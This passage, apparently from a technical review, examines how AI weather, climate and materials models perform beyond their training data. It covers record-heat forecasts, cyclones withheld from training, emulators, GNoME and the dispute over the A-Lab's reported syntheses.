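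The share of missed records is also subject to the forecaster's dilemma, because a forecaster could reduce it to zero by adding one unrealistically hot run to an ensemble. The post-processed forecasts did overstate the chance of records. For every 100 records their probabilities implied, 72 occurred.

The study is also a weaker test of extrapolation than it looks. According to Van Velthoven and colleagues, the version of WeatherNext 2 behind the 2022 forecasts was trained on data up to 2021, four years past the end of the period used to define the records. Some of the 2022 values counted as records may therefore lie within the range of the model's training data for that place and month.

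In *On the Predictive Skill of Artificial Intelligence-based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, Almeida, Fernández-Torres and colleagues (2026) ran three deterministic AI models, including GraphCast and FuXi, each from 50 slightly different starting states. The resulting ensembles came closer to IFS-ENS and to an AI ensemble trained for probabilistic forecasting, but still performed worse than both. A good ensemble therefore probably depends on training the model to represent a range of outcomes, as well as on running it many times.

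### Further beyond the record

Van Velthoven and colleagues accounted for the training dates by using ERA5 records from 1979 to 2021, a span that covers the training period of every AI model they tested. They compared IFS-ENS with four AI ensembles: WeatherNext 2, ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast and GenCast-mini, a small version of GenCast. They tested forecasts of heat, cold and wind over land in 2022, made two to ten days ahead, on a grid with cells about 165 kilometres wide at the equator.

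They also measured how far the weather went beyond each record. They expressed this depth in units of the year-to-year standard deviation of that month's highest (or lowest) value. If the July record is 38 degrees and July's highest temperature has a standard deviation of 1.5 degrees, a depth of 2 means 41 degrees.

Two days ahead, the four AI ensembles had threshold-weighted scores 18–34% better than IFS-ENS for heat records and 34–41% better for cold records. At ten days, their advantage shrank to 2–10% for heat and 9–17% for cold. For heat two days ahead, the advantage grew to 55–62% at a depth of 2. If the AI ensembles' forecasts were capped near the local record, one would expect their advantage to shrink with depth.

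But only 28 of about 4.8 million combinations of grid cell and time reached that depth for heat, and several of those may belong to the same heatwave. Nearly all the cases in the score therefore had no such heat. IFS-ENS gave far too much probability to extreme heat. Its probabilities implied more than eight times as many cases at a depth of 2 as ERA5 contained, so an AI ensemble could beat it just by giving fewer false alarms. When the threshold was the record itself, about 99% of WeatherNext 2's gain came from cases in which no record was broken.

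Avoiding false alarms is part of forecasting skill, because people stop acting on warnings that are usually wrong. Forecasting extreme heat well when it occurs is a different skill. On the 28 cases that did occur, WeatherNext 2's ordinary CRPS was 17.9% worse than that of IFS-ENS. But selecting cases by outcome favours a forecaster that predicts extreme heat too often, as IFS-ENS did, so the data don't show which of the two is better at forecasting the most extreme heat when it happens.

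The evidence in favour of the AI ensembles is stronger for cold. On the 203 cold cases at a depth of 2, all four AI ensembles had lower threshold-weighted scores than IFS-ENS when forecasting two days ahead, and WeatherNext 2's score was about half that of IFS-ENS.

The wind results are mixed. Two days ahead, three of the AI ensembles scored 16–19% better than IFS-ENS on wind records, but GenCast-mini scored 29% worse. At ten days and a depth of 2, WeatherNext 2 and U-Cast also scored about 5% worse than IFS-ENS, while ArchesWeatherGen still scored better.

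The two preprints define the occurrence ratio in opposite ways. Wessel and colleagues divide observed records by forecast records, so their 1.48 means IFS-ENS forecast too few records. Van Velthoven and colleagues divide forecast records by observed records, so their 8.31 at a depth of 2 means IFS-ENS forecast far too many. The two figures also use different depths and references.

### Two versions of the truth

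ERA5 and HRES-fc0 often differ on whether a record occurred. For 2022, Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 heat records in ERA5 and 795,818 in HRES-fc0, but only 317,268 appeared in both. About half of the ERA5 records were missing from HRES-fc0, although many of the mismatched records fell on similar days in nearby grid cells.

One reason is that HRES-fc0 comes from a newer version of ECMWF's model with a finer grid, about 9 kilometres compared with 31 for ERA5, so it shows more detail in mountains and along coasts. (The preprint's main text swaps these resolutions, but its appendix has them right.) Another is that HRES-fc0 has no comparably long archive, so the researchers compare both products with past records from ERA5. If HRES-fc0 is always slightly warmer or windier than ERA5 in some place, it will appear to break records there in unremarkable weather. The effect can be large for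 wind. For 2020, Zhang and colleagues counted 53,345 wind records in ERA5 and 338,235 in HRES-fc0.

Changing the reference weakens Wessel and colleagues' main result. When they scored the forecasts against ERA5, IFS-ENS had a better Brier score for records than either AI ensemble at 72 hours, the lead time of the headline figures, though the AI ensembles were still ahead at 84 hours. A version of GenCast trained only on ERA5 showed the opposite pattern for 2020, clearly beating IFS-ENS against ERA5 but doing worst of all against HRES-fc0.

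Wessel and colleagues compared the forecasts with thermometer readings from 5,778 weather stations. This is a more independent check because none of the AI models trained directly on station readings, although both ERA5 and HRES-fc0 use them. For station heat records, WeatherNext 2's Brier score was 10% better than that of IFS-ENS at 72 hours and 19% better at 84 hours. WeatherGen's was 7% and 16% better at the same lead times.

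This is the best evidence for the AI ensembles, because it doesn't depend on choosing between the two weather products. Even so, about half of the station records were hotter than every forecast in the AI ensembles, and 62–63% were hotter than every forecast in IFS-ENS. Some of these misses are unavoidable, because a single thermometer's reading can differ from the average temperature of the grid cell around it.

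The reference matters even more for the April study. When Van Velthoven and colleagues reran the 2020 comparison, they took heat records from ERA5 and scored every model against both products. The RMSE of the two-day forecasts, in kelvin, was:

| Model | Scored against ERA5 | Scored against HRES-fc0 |
|---|---|---|
| HRES | 2.27 | 0.87 |
| GraphCast | 1.42 | 1.40 |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.48 | 1.42 |
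| FuXi | 1.42 | 1.49 |

All three AI models beat HRES in the table's first column but lose to it in the second, although both columns score the same forecasts on the same cases. In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues followed the usual practice of scoring the AI models against ERA5 and HRES against HRES-fc0. Scored that way, GraphCast gets 1.42 in the table and HRES gets 0.87, which makes HRES appear far better.

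The pairing also gives HRES a less obvious advantage. The cases are chosen because they are extreme in ERA5, so selection by outcome fully affects the AI models' scores. HRES-fc0 is often less extreme in the same cases, as Zhang and colleagues noticed, which makes them easier for HRES. In the rerun, HRES's error rose from 0.87 to 1.16 K when HRES-fc0 was used to choose the records as well as to score the forecasts.

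Zhang and colleagues' tests of the live-data models don't have this flaw, because they used HRES-fc0 throughout. But HRES-fc0 comes from the same model as HRES, so the two may share errors that make HRES look better than it is. Selecting cases by forecast doesn't resolve this. Van Velthoven and colleagues found that when GraphCast and HRES both predicted a heat record, GraphCast was closer to ERA5 and HRES was closer to HRES-fc0.

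The case for HRES is stronger on wind. In the rerun, it had the lowest error on wind records that occurred, regardless of which product was used to identify the records and which was used to score the forecasts. Part of this advantage may come from forecasting strong winds more often. HRES predicted 4,438 wind records two days ahead and GraphCast predicted 1,210, while ERA5 contained 2,676 and HRES-fc0 contained 5,096. About three-quarters of HRES's predicted wind records were false alarms when checked against ERA5, and about half were when checked against HRES-fc0.

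The choice of reference also affects the October results for other AI ensembles. Against HRES-fc0, the three ensembles in Van Velthoven and colleagues' study that were trained only on ERA5 generally did worse than IFS-ENS near the heat record, but most moved ahead at greater depths. The growth of the heat advantage with depth is therefore fairly robust, but the advantage at the record itself is not.

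### Local records and unfamiliar weather

In slides dated 7 May 2026, before either October preprint appeared, Zhang and colleagues described their own evaluation of probabilistic AI forecasts as ongoing.

The evidence no longer supports a general claim that AI models cannot forecast beyond the extremes in their training data. For heat and cold in 2022, the AI ensembles did at least as well as IFS-ENS on most measures, and station readings gave the same result for heat. But both preprints cover the same year, and therefore the same heatwaves, so they are not independent confirmation. The April finding still matters to anyone who uses a deterministic AI forecast for warnings because, whatever the cause, a forecast of the average will give too few warnings of record heat and understate how hot it gets.

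Zhang and colleagues are also right on the broader point that average scores don't establish how a model performs on records. A model can be better on average and worse on records, or the reverse. Over all wind cases two days ahead, ArchesWeatherGen and U-Cast had a CRPS about 19% worse than IFS-ENS, yet they were better on wind records. A forecasting service that cares about records has to score its forecasts of them, and should report which reference it used.

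Neither side has shown how AI models behave in weather unlike any in their training data. All three studies defined records by place and month, so their records include some weather that was in the training data for other places and exclude new combinations of ordinary values. For instance, Britain first reached 40°C in July 2022, but the training data already included such temperatures in Spain. Forecasting the British record may only have required a model to apply what it learned from one region to another.

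Wessel and colleagues suggest removing extreme events from the training data, retraining the model and checking whether it can still forecast them. This is a more direct test than counting more local records, which won't resolve the question because the count doesn't show how closely each event resembles something the model trained on elsewhere.

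## Storms withheld from training, and warmer climates

Researchers have tested how AI models handle unfamiliar storms by deleting the strongest storms from the training archive, retraining the model and having it forecast storms as strong as the deleted ones. The OpenFold experiments used the same method with protein folds.

Withholding strong storms from training is a cleaner test than waiting for new records. When a model forecasts a new record badly, the weather may have been too unfamiliar, or it may have been hard for any model to forecast. Researchers can separate these explanations by having two copies of a model forecast the same storms, where the copies differ only in whether their training data included strong storms. The storms are equally hard for both, so a consistent gap in accuracy must come from the missing data.

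The main drawback is the amount of computing required, because every set of deletions needs new training runs. Researchers therefore tend to use small or older models, and a larger, later model might behave differently. Forecasters also use the full version of a model, not the copy with missing data. The copy's errors show how that type of model handles a gap in its training data, but not how accurate the full version is.

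### FourCastNet without strong cyclones

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran such an experiment on FourCastNet, an AI model that forecasts 20 atmospheric variables in six-hour steps (*Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, 2025). They use "gray swan" for a weather event that is physically possible but stronger than any in the training data.

Tropical cyclones, which include hurricanes and typhoons, range from Category 1 to Category 5. The lower the air pressure at a cyclone's centre, the stronger it usually is. The team used a pressure of 988 hectopascals (hPa) in ERA5 as the rough boundary of Category 3, and prepared five versions of the 1979–2015 training data:

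| Version | Global snapshots removed from the training data |
|---|---|
| Full | None |
| Random | A quarter, chosen at random from those without strong cyclones |
| No strong cyclones | All with pressure below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics, also about a quarter |
| No Western Pacific | Those with such low pressure in the tropical Western Pacific |
| No North Atlantic | Those with such low pressure in the tropical North Atlantic |

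The random version is a control. If models trained on it do as well as models trained on the full version, having less data can't by itself explain a failure with the others. The team trained FourCastNet five times on each dataset, using different random starting values each time. Each of the 25 runs took about a week on four processors.

They then tested the models on 20 storms from 2018–2023 whose pressure in ERA5 stayed below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours, which they treat as Category 5. More storms reached Category 5 by wind speed in those years, but the study uses ERA5 as its reference throughout. For each storm, they ran all five copies of each version from 51 slightly different starting states, which gave 255 forecasts per version.

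The main example is Hurricane Lee in 2023, whose winds strengthened by 85 miles per hour in a single day. In forecasts from the full and random versions, this strengthening came about a day late, but almost all of the forecasts reached Category 5. In every forecast from the version trained without strong cyclones, Lee weakened at first and then strengthened slowly, and its pressure stayed above 980 hPa for all five days. A forecaster relying on that version would have expected a Category 3 storm and had no sign that the forecast was wrong.

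The pattern was the same across all 20 storms. When the forecasts began a day before a storm crossed 988 hPa, the version trained without strong cyclones had some skill on the first day. After that, the strengthening slowed sharply, and the typical forecast barely got below 980 hPa, about 8 hPa beyond the training limit. Reaching Category 5 required going at least 18 hPa beyond it. When the forecasts began a day after the crossing, with the storm already stronger than any in the training data, this version forecast that the storm would weaken. A few forecasts fell to 970 hPa, but only because the simulation had become unstable.

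The full and random versions also forecast storms that were somewhat too weak. As with heat records, this may be partly because they forecast an average of possible outcomes. But averaging and choosing the storms by their outcome affect every version, so neither readily explains why the version trained without strong cyclones did so much worse.

Ordinary scores would not have shown any of this. Sun and colleagues found that the full, random and no-strong-cyclone versions forecast global weather, tropical weather and Category 1 and 2 cyclones about equally well. The no-strong-cyclone version also forecast the paths of Category 5 storms about as well as the full version. A cyclone's path depends mostly on large-scale winds, which are not rare.

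The experiment is strong evidence that FourCastNet can't extrapolate from Category 2 storms to Category 5. That is a big jump, though, because the team also removed Categories 3 and 4 from the training data. A model in current use has trained on many Category 5 storms and might one day have to forecast one slightly stronger than any of them. The experiment doesn't measure how well it would do that. Sun and colleagues expect other AI weather models to have the same weakness because they learn in a similar way, but they tested only FourCastNet.

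### Learning from storms elsewhere

The training data without strong cyclones still included many air pressures below 988 hPa, from storms outside the tropics. Those storms get their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, while tropical cyclones get theirs from condensing water vapour and have their strongest winds close to the centre. Sun and colleagues suggest that the low pressures didn't help the model because they came with different wind patterns. Based on pressure values alone, the Category 5 storms would have seemed similar to the training data.

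Training on strong cyclones from another ocean did help. One version of the model was trained without strong storms from the Western Pacific, and another without those from the North Atlantic. Both still forecast that every test storm in the missing region would intensify, and many of their forecasts were well below 970 hPa. For 3 of the 13 Western Pacific storms, the version without strong storms from that region did about as well as the full version. The Western Pacific accounted for about half of the snapshots removed from the no-strong-cyclone version and the North Atlantic for only 9%, so the North Atlantic test left most of the strong storms in the training data.

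A related paper, *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025), calls the two abilities extrapolation and translocation. Extrapolation means forecasting a strong event after training only on weaker ones. Translocation means forecasting an event that is new to one region after training on similar events, at least as strong, in other regions.

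Their main case is the storm that flooded Dubai in April 2024. In ERA5, 60 millimetres of rain fell in 12 hours, averaged over a box about 100 kilometres wide. The most in the training data for that box was 33. Five days ahead, GraphCast forecast a peak of 55 millimetres, and eight days ahead about 41. FuXi got the timing right but forecast only about 25 millimetres five days ahead. One day ahead it forecast 44, so the local record was not a hard limit for FuXi either. (ECMWF's physics-based model also forecast the storm fairly well.)

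To test whether translocation could explain GraphCast's success, the researchers searched the training data for storms of the same type between 20 and 50 degrees north, excluding tropical cyclones. They found many with at least as much rain as Dubai's, up to 126 millimetres in 12 hours. They also looked at the cause of the rain. The northward wind and the humidity around Dubai were each high but not unprecedented. Their combination was new for the region but had occurred elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere.

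They next measured how much GraphCast's six-hour rainfall forecast for Dubai changes when the input at any other point on the globe changes slightly. Conditions near Dubai mattered most, but points from the eastern Atlantic to the eastern Pacific had some influence. The researchers take this as support for translocation, but the support is weak because the test shows which current weather affects the forecast, not which past storms shaped the model. A network that applies the same rule at every location could transfer a pattern between regions even if it used only local inputs.

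The test for extrapolation is also indirect. Sun and colleagues took the five wettest storms of this type from 2020–2023, each with around 90 to 100 millimetres of rain in 12 hours. GraphCast's five-day forecasts peaked at 30 to 60 millimetres. They argue that a model that underpredicts storms within its training range is unlikely to extrapolate beyond it. But they chose the storms for their extreme rainfall, so even a perfect forecast of the average outcome would fall short. They acknowledge that blurring of small-scale detail may have hidden some ability to extrapolate.

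A direct test would require retraining GraphCast without the similar storms, which the researchers considered too expensive. The Dubai result fits the one-ocean experiments well and makes translocation the more likely explanation. It adds little to the evidence that AI models can't extrapolate.

### Cyclones in newer models

FourCastNet is an early model that gives a single forecast. In an October 2026 preprint, *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues compared IFS-ENS with three newer, probabilistic AI models: GenCast, FourCastNet 3 and FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2. They used 178 cyclones, 125 from 2021–2023 and 53 from 2025.

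The researchers turned the positions in each ensemble into a probability map and scored how much probability fell near the cyclone's actual position. For 2025, FGN beat IFS-ENS on about 90% of the storms in this comparison, and the live version of GenCast beat it on 78%. For 2021–2023, a version of GenCast trained only on ERA5 beat IFS-ENS on 68% of storms, and FourCastNet 3 beat it on 58%.

These scores cover 147 of the 178 storms, because each ensemble had to contain enough forecasts in which the cyclone appeared. The test also included only cyclones that formed, so false alarms didn't count. But Chalumeau and colleagues cite another benchmark, TCBench, in which an American physics-based ensemble predicted cyclone tracks better than the AI ensembles tested.

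Intensity was still a weakness. In 2025, FGN and GenCast underestimated the strongest winds at short and medium lead times, while the average error of IFS-ENS stayed below 10%. The comparison may favour IFS-ENS, because the reference, HRES-fc0, comes from the same forecasting centre. For 2021–2023, GenCast scored better overall than FourCastNet 3 around cyclones, but its error in peak wind was larger for about the first six days.

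Part of the problem may come from the training data, ERA5, which understates the peak winds of cyclones. FGN and the live GenCast were trained further on HRES-fc0, which has stronger winds, but their forecast intensities remained closer to those in ERA5. Chalumeau and colleagues note that this resemblance doesn't prove that ERA5 caused the weak winds.

The models made storms too weak but reproduced the link between wind and pressure. On a scale where −1 means the strongest winds always accompany the lowest pressures, the correlation was −0.83 for FGN and −0.84 for GenCast, compared with −0.88 in HRES-fc0.

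The study doesn't test the 2025 result on extrapolation, because these models were trained with strong cyclones left in the data. It does show that newer models can also forecast a cyclone's track well but its intensity poorly, as FourCastNet did when trained without strong cyclones. Poor intensity forecasts therefore don't mean that a model fails on cyclones in general.

### A rainfall generator tested on withheld storms

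Tsao, Chaney and colleagues (2026) challenge the 2025 result most directly in *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*. Their model, StormGen, generates many possible continuations of a storm from its first hours of rain, and is meant to help engineers plan for floods where rainfall records are short. They trained it on hourly rainfall over southeast Texas from 2015 to 2024.

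To test StormGen on storms withheld from training, the researchers removed the 96 storm windows with the most extreme combinations of duration and peak rainfall from the training data. These included Hurricane Harvey, which flooded Houston in 2017. StormGen then generated 32 continuations for each withheld window.

For a typical withheld storm, 34.4% of the continuations came within a factor of 1.25 of both its duration and its peak rainfall. If a storm lasted 40 hours and peaked at 80 millimetres per hour, a continuation this close would last 32 to 50 hours and peak at 64 to 100 millimetres per hour. The share of continuations this close didn't fall steadily as the storms became more severe.

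For Harvey, the team gave StormGen a single hour of rainfall. Its 64 continuations lasted between 32 and 96 hours, a range that includes the 71 hours of available data. In two Houston watersheds, the generated storms' median rainfall over the next 24 hours was 268 millimetres, about 60% more than the 168 millimetres in the reference.

These results weaken the 2025 finding only slightly, because StormGen had an easier task. The team told it to generate an extreme storm, using a description based on the training data. FourCastNet had to predict from the state of the atmosphere that a storm would become extreme. The boundary also applied to combinations of properties, so StormGen may have trained on long storms and intense storms separately. Combining length and intensity is a smaller step than exceeding every value in the archive.

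The preprint also has problems. Its supplement gives no protocol for the withholding test and describes a model that starts from six hours of rainfall, not the single hour used for Harvey. One supplementary figure's caption calls the forecasts it compares "constructed examples". A test of whether generated storms improve flood planning added altered versions of the reference data in place of StormGen's output. The introduction says that adding scenarios to 12 historical storms raised coverage of possible floods from 60% to 76%, but the results section gives 72.4% and 96.6%. The rainfall reference is itself the output of a weather model. The withholding results need independent confirmation before they can count as strong evidence.

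### Climates that nobody has observed

Every storm in these tests occurred in the recent climate. Nobody has observed a climate several degrees warmer with modern instruments, so there are no records of one to check AI forecasts against. To test AI in such a climate, researchers have to treat the output of a physics-based climate model as the truth.

The usual AI system for this purpose is an emulator, which learns to reproduce a climate model's output in a small fraction of the computing time. *Emulating the Forced Response of Climate Models with Generative Machine Learning* (Clyne, Kaltenborn and colleagues, 2026) describes an emulator of the French climate model IPSL-CM6A-LR. The emulator starts from two months of the climate model's output, takes in the concentrations of greenhouse gases and other pollutants, and predicts the climate month by month up to 2100. One run takes about a minute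 and a half. The team trained the emulator on simulations of the pre-industrial climate, the historical climate and five future scenarios.

Two of their tests involve extreme conditions. The first is SSP5-8.5, a scenario with very high emissions, in which carbon dioxide exceeds the highest level in the training data from around 2081, or for about the last 20 of the scenario's 85 years. In the second, carbon dioxide quadruples at once. The oceans take a long time to warm, so an emulator that had only learned to match each carbon dioxide level with a temperature would predict far too rapid warming.

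Clyne and colleagues conclude that their emulator remains physically consistent under such strong extrapolation. But they list both experiments as validation data, which developers use to choose between designs, so neither is a blind test. They kept only one scenario, SSP5-3.4, out of those choices. Its carbon dioxide peaks in mid-century and then declines, so it is a much weaker test of extrapolation.

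Their results for a milder scenario, SSP4-3.4, show how an emulator can get the right temperature for the wrong reasons. The team compared two versions that differed in how often training hid some of the gases and pollutants. Over the last decade of the scenario, their temperature errors were 0.99 and 0.98 K. The researchers tested the effect of each gas by holding it at its pre-industrial level. Only the first version got the direction of methane's effect right, and both got ozone's wrong. The two versions agree on the combined effect but could diverge in a future where methane falls and carbon dioxide keeps rising.

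Even a perfect test score would only show that the emulator matches the climate model. If a scenario warms the planet by 4 K in the climate model but would warm the real planet by 3 K, an emulator with a perfect score would be wrong by 1 K.

Emulators may also be unreliable for rare storms. Researchers build them partly because they can simulate thousands of years with little computing power, which should help estimate how often the worst storms occur. Sun and colleagues warn that if emulators can't generate storms stronger than those in their training data, the extra simulated years add little information about such storms.

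### Adding physics

Hybrid climate models use physical equations to calculate the large-scale movement of air and a neural network to estimate the effects of processes too small for the grid, such as clouds. Developers hope the equations will hold in any climate and limit the network's errors.

The network can still fail in unfamiliar conditions. Stanley-Clamp and colleagues, who found that performance across seasons can help predict performance across decades, also used seasons to test seven network designs for hybrid models, including five top entries in a public competition. They trained each network on one season and tested it on the others. Because some seasons are harder to predict, they divided each network's error by that of the same design trained on the season being tested. If a winter-trained network has an error of 3 in summer and a summer-trained one has an error of 2, the ratio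 is 1.5.

Across 336 trained networks, the ratio generally rose as the seasons became less alike. All the data came from a simulation of a stable climate, so the test included no warming. The test also didn't run the networks inside a full climate model, where the physical equations might correct some errors or make them worse.

They then tried building physics into the part that learns to predict sunlight and heat radiation at the ground. Their simplest model used physical formulas with 38 adjustable numbers and separate rules for clear and cloudy skies. It lost the least accuracy outside its training season but was the least accurate within it. A second model also treated clear and cloudy skies separately, but with a neural network for each that received only the relevant inputs. It lost less accuracy in other seasons than the ordinary networks and was more accurate in its training season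 than the formulas. The main text gives no percentage for the improvement. The method requires someone to know in advance how to divide the problem.

Another approach is to choose inputs whose range changes little as the climate warms, such as relative humidity. At 70% relative humidity, a cubic metre of air contains about 21 grams of water vapour at 30°C and about 28 grams at 35°C. A network that takes the amount of vapour as its input could be outside its training range on the hotter day, but one that takes relative humidity would receive 70% both times. The temperature itself may still be outside that range. Stanley-Clamp and colleagues cite earlier work in which such climate-invariant inputs improved performance in other climates, but they don't say by how much.

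Physical constraints may not help with the strongest storms. Above the lowest layer of the atmosphere, the winds in a tropical cyclone roughly satisfy

$$g\,\frac{\partial Z}{\partial r}=\frac{V^2}{r}+fV$$

where $Z$ is the height of a surface of constant pressure, $r$ is the distance from the storm's centre, $V$ is the speed of the wind around it, $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity and $f$ measures the effect of the Earth's rotation. The left side is the inward push of the pressure difference, and the right side is the outward push from the wind's circular motion and the Earth's rotation.

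Sun and colleagues found that FourCastNet's forecasts broke this balance within about 200 kilometres of the centre, whether or not its training data included strong cyclones. The version trained with strong cyclones forecast Category 5 storms far better, but its forecasts were not noticeably more consistent with the physics. The missing balance is therefore probably not the main reason the version trained without them failed, and constraining the model to satisfy it might not correct that failure.

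They see more promise in using physics-based models to simulate storms stronger than any on record and adding them to the training data. An AI model trained this way would not have to extrapolate to storms of that strength, but its forecasts would depend on whether the simulated storms were realistic.

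## When search carries a model away from its test data

Unlike weather forecasters, developers of drugs and materials can choose which cases to study, and they often use a model to do it. The model scores a huge number of candidates, and only those with the best scores go on to further calculations or to a laboratory. A candidate can score well because it is good or because the model is wrong about it, so a search for the best candidates also picks out the ones the model overrates most.

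### How selection favours errors

Suppose a team wants an alloy that melts above 1,100°C and has a million candidates, all of which melt at 1,000°C. The team's model predicts melting points with errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 30 degrees. The team selects the candidates with a predicted melting point above 1,100°C, of which there will be about 430. The model is exactly as accurate as its test score indicated, but it is wrong by more than 100 degrees about every alloy the team selected. A random test of 1,000 candidates would probably have contained no overestimate that large.

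A model usually becomes less accurate when it is used to search for something better than anything known. Fannjiang and Listgarten (2023) explain in *Is novelty predictable?* that a protein with a property value nobody has observed must have a new sequence, so the search has to move outside the training data, where the model is least trustworthy. In one example from *Beyond the training set* (2023), a program searched for protein sequences with ever higher predicted scores. The model had a low error on randomly withheld data, but its error rose sharply as the search went on.

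The reweighting formula for test scores is hard to apply here because the mix of cases in use, $q(x)$, depends on the model. A retrained model will rank different candidates highest and so create a different mix. Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022) conclude in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem* that a model's error on the designs it helped to choose has an unknown and possibly complex relationship with its error on the training data.

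### When good candidates are rare

A model can produce mostly false finds in a search even if its error rates are the same as they were on its test. Suppose a classifier passes 90% of stable materials and 1% of unstable ones. On a balanced test with 1,000 of each, it passes 900 stable materials and 10 unstable ones, so about 99% of the materials it passes are stable. In a search of a million candidates, of which 1,000 are stable, it passes 900 stable materials and 9,990 unstable ones, so only about 8% are stable.

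If $\pi$ is the share of candidates that are stable, $c$ the share of stable ones the classifier catches and $f$ the share of unstable ones it wrongly passes, the share of finds that are real is

$$\text{precision}=\frac{c\,\pi}{c\,\pi+f\,(1-\pi)}$$

In this example, $f$ would have to fall from 1% to 0.09% for half the finds to be real. Confirming a rate that low at 95% confidence would take about 3,300 unstable test cases with no false passes.

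A precision of 8% can still be very useful. A chemist would need to test about 1,000 random candidates to find each stable material, but only about 12 from the classifier's list. But someone who treats the list as a catalogue of discoveries will be wrong about most of it. *Model-free selective inference under covariate shift via weighted conformal p-values* (2023) therefore develops methods to limit the expected share of false discoveries among the selected candidates, rather than the average error over all candidates.

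### GNoME's predicted crystals

The largest search of this kind in materials science is GNoME, a Google DeepMind project that looks for stable crystals. A crystal counts as stable if no mixture of other materials with the same overall composition has a lower energy, so the label depends on which competing materials are known. Suppose a compound AB has an energy of −300 millielectronvolts (meV) per atom relative to its pure elements, the lowest known for its composition. Someone then finds that A₃B and AB₃ both have energies of −350 meV per atom. An equal mixture of the two has the same composition as AB but a lower energy, so AB is now 50 meV per atom above the convex hull, the boundary set by the lowest-energy materials and their mixtures.

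In *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (2023), Merchant, Batzner and colleagues generated more than a billion candidate structures by modifying known crystals. Neural networks picked out the promising ones, and the team calculated their energies with density functional theory (DFT), an approximate quantum method. They added the results to the training data and repeated the process for six rounds. The share of selected structures that DFT confirmed as stable rose from under 6% to over 80%.

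This is a good way to deal with the shift that a search creates. The 80% comes from candidates the networks had selected, so it already reflects how rare stable crystals are. Each round's mistakes also became training data for the next. The search found 2.2 million structures that were stable compared with the materials in earlier databases. Many of them compete with each other, and 381,000 remained on the updated hull.

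But the hit rate measures agreement with DFT. One part of the DFT energy formula has no known exact form, so users have to approximate it, and GNoME used a common approximation called PBE. When Merchant and colleagues checked their two- and three-element crystals with a more accurate approximation, 84% remained stable, compared with about 90% for the Materials Project, an established database of calculated materials. So the search doesn't seem to have done much to favor crystals that only appear stable because of errors in PBE, though this check is still a calculation.

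There is much less laboratory evidence. Merchant and colleagues found that 736 of their structures matched crystals that experimenters had made independently. These matches are encouraging, but they cover only about 0.2% of the 381,000 structures. We can't calculate a failure rate from them, because nobody knows how many of the remaining structures are impossible to make and how many are untried.

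### What the A-Lab made

The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, tried to make predicted materials. It mixes and heats powders, then uses machine learning to identify the products from their X-ray patterns. Its targets came from the Materials Project, and the team cross-checked them against DeepMind's data. The original paper, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy, Fei and colleagues, 2023), claimed 41 new compounds from 58 attempts in 17 days, according to Chemistry World (2024).

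Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, concluded that none of the materials were new. They examined 36 syntheses in which the target supposedly made up more than half of the product, including two that had needed human help, and found at least one problem in 35 of them:

| Problem | Syntheses affected |
|---|---|
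| No evidence for the predicted ordering of atoms, although a disordered version was already known | 24 |
| Very poor fit to the X-ray data | 18 |
| The structure fitted to the data was not the one predicted | 8 |
| Compound already reported | 3 |

The first problem is mainly a prediction error. DFT can't represent a position in a crystal that is part magnesium and part nickel, so the Materials Project assigns each position to a single element. In real crystals, elements often share positions at random. The predicted form of Mg₃NiO₄, for instance, has magnesium and nickel in separate positions, which should produce an X-ray peak near 21 degrees, but the peak was missing. The product's repeating unit measured 4.203 ångströms, about a quarter of the way from magnesium oxide (4.214) to nickel oxide (4.172), as expected for a random mixture with three magnesium atoms for every nickel atom. Chemists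 have studied such mixtures for years.

Poor fits are errors in identifying what the laboratory made. To identify a product, the software adjusts a proposed structure until its calculated X-ray pattern matches the measured one. Leeman and colleagues found that known compounds explained the pattern better in several cases. Sometimes X-rays can't distinguish two possible structures. For three of the five lead–antimony oxides among the products, the ordered and disordered forms would produce almost the same pattern. The A-Lab also used machine learning to read the patterns, so the reference for judging the predictions was partly the output of a model.

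Gerbrand Ceder, one of the laboratory's leaders, replied in December 2023 with more data that he said confirmed the syntheses. According to Chemistry World, he accepted that a human could analyse the samples better but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. In an *Author Correction* published in *Nature* in January 2026 (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2026), the team said that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily to science. The team had also re-analysed the X-ray patterns by hand, and reviewers had checked the work. The team confirmed 36 of 40 reported successes, found the other four inconclusive, and removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake.

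The corrected paper, now titled *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, reports 36 successes from 57 targets (63%), though these are not the same 36 that Leeman and colleagues examined. It counts a partly disordered version of a target as a success. The two sides therefore now disagree little about novelty, but they still disagree about what some of the samples contain. According to the correction, each of the 36 patterns can be fitted satisfactorily only if the target is included, while Leeman and colleagues explain some of them with known materials alone.

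*Geographic-style maps with a local novelty distance* describes a separate search of the main database of experimental crystals. The search found close geometric matches for all 43 materials that the A-Lab originally reported, including the two made with human help. Only two of the matches had the same composition, so the result shows that the structures were familiar, but not that every compound was already known.

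The 63% is also a poor estimate of how many predicted crystals are real, because the team chose targets that should survive in air and because a failed synthesis doesn't prove that a material is unstable. Slow reactions explained 11 of the failures, and regrinding and reheating the samples by hand produced two more of the targets.

Three failures did seem to come from errors in DFT. Every attempt to make La₅Mn₅O₁₆ instead produced LaMnO₃, a well-known material that DFT places 120 meV per atom above the hull. A network that matched DFT perfectly would reject LaMnO₃, which chemists can make, and recommend La₅Mn₅O₁₆, which may not be stable.

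### Interatomic potentials that are too soft

To learn how a material behaves when it is heated or squeezed, researchers need the forces between its atoms as well as its energy. DFT can calculate them but is too slow for large simulations. A machine-learned interatomic potential is a much faster substitute, trained on DFT results. It estimates an energy $E_i$ for each atom from the types and positions of its neighbours and adds these up. The force on each atom is the slope of the total energy as that atom moves:

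$$E=\sum_i E_i,\qquad \mathbf{f}_i=-\frac{\partial E}{\partial \mathbf{r}_i}$$

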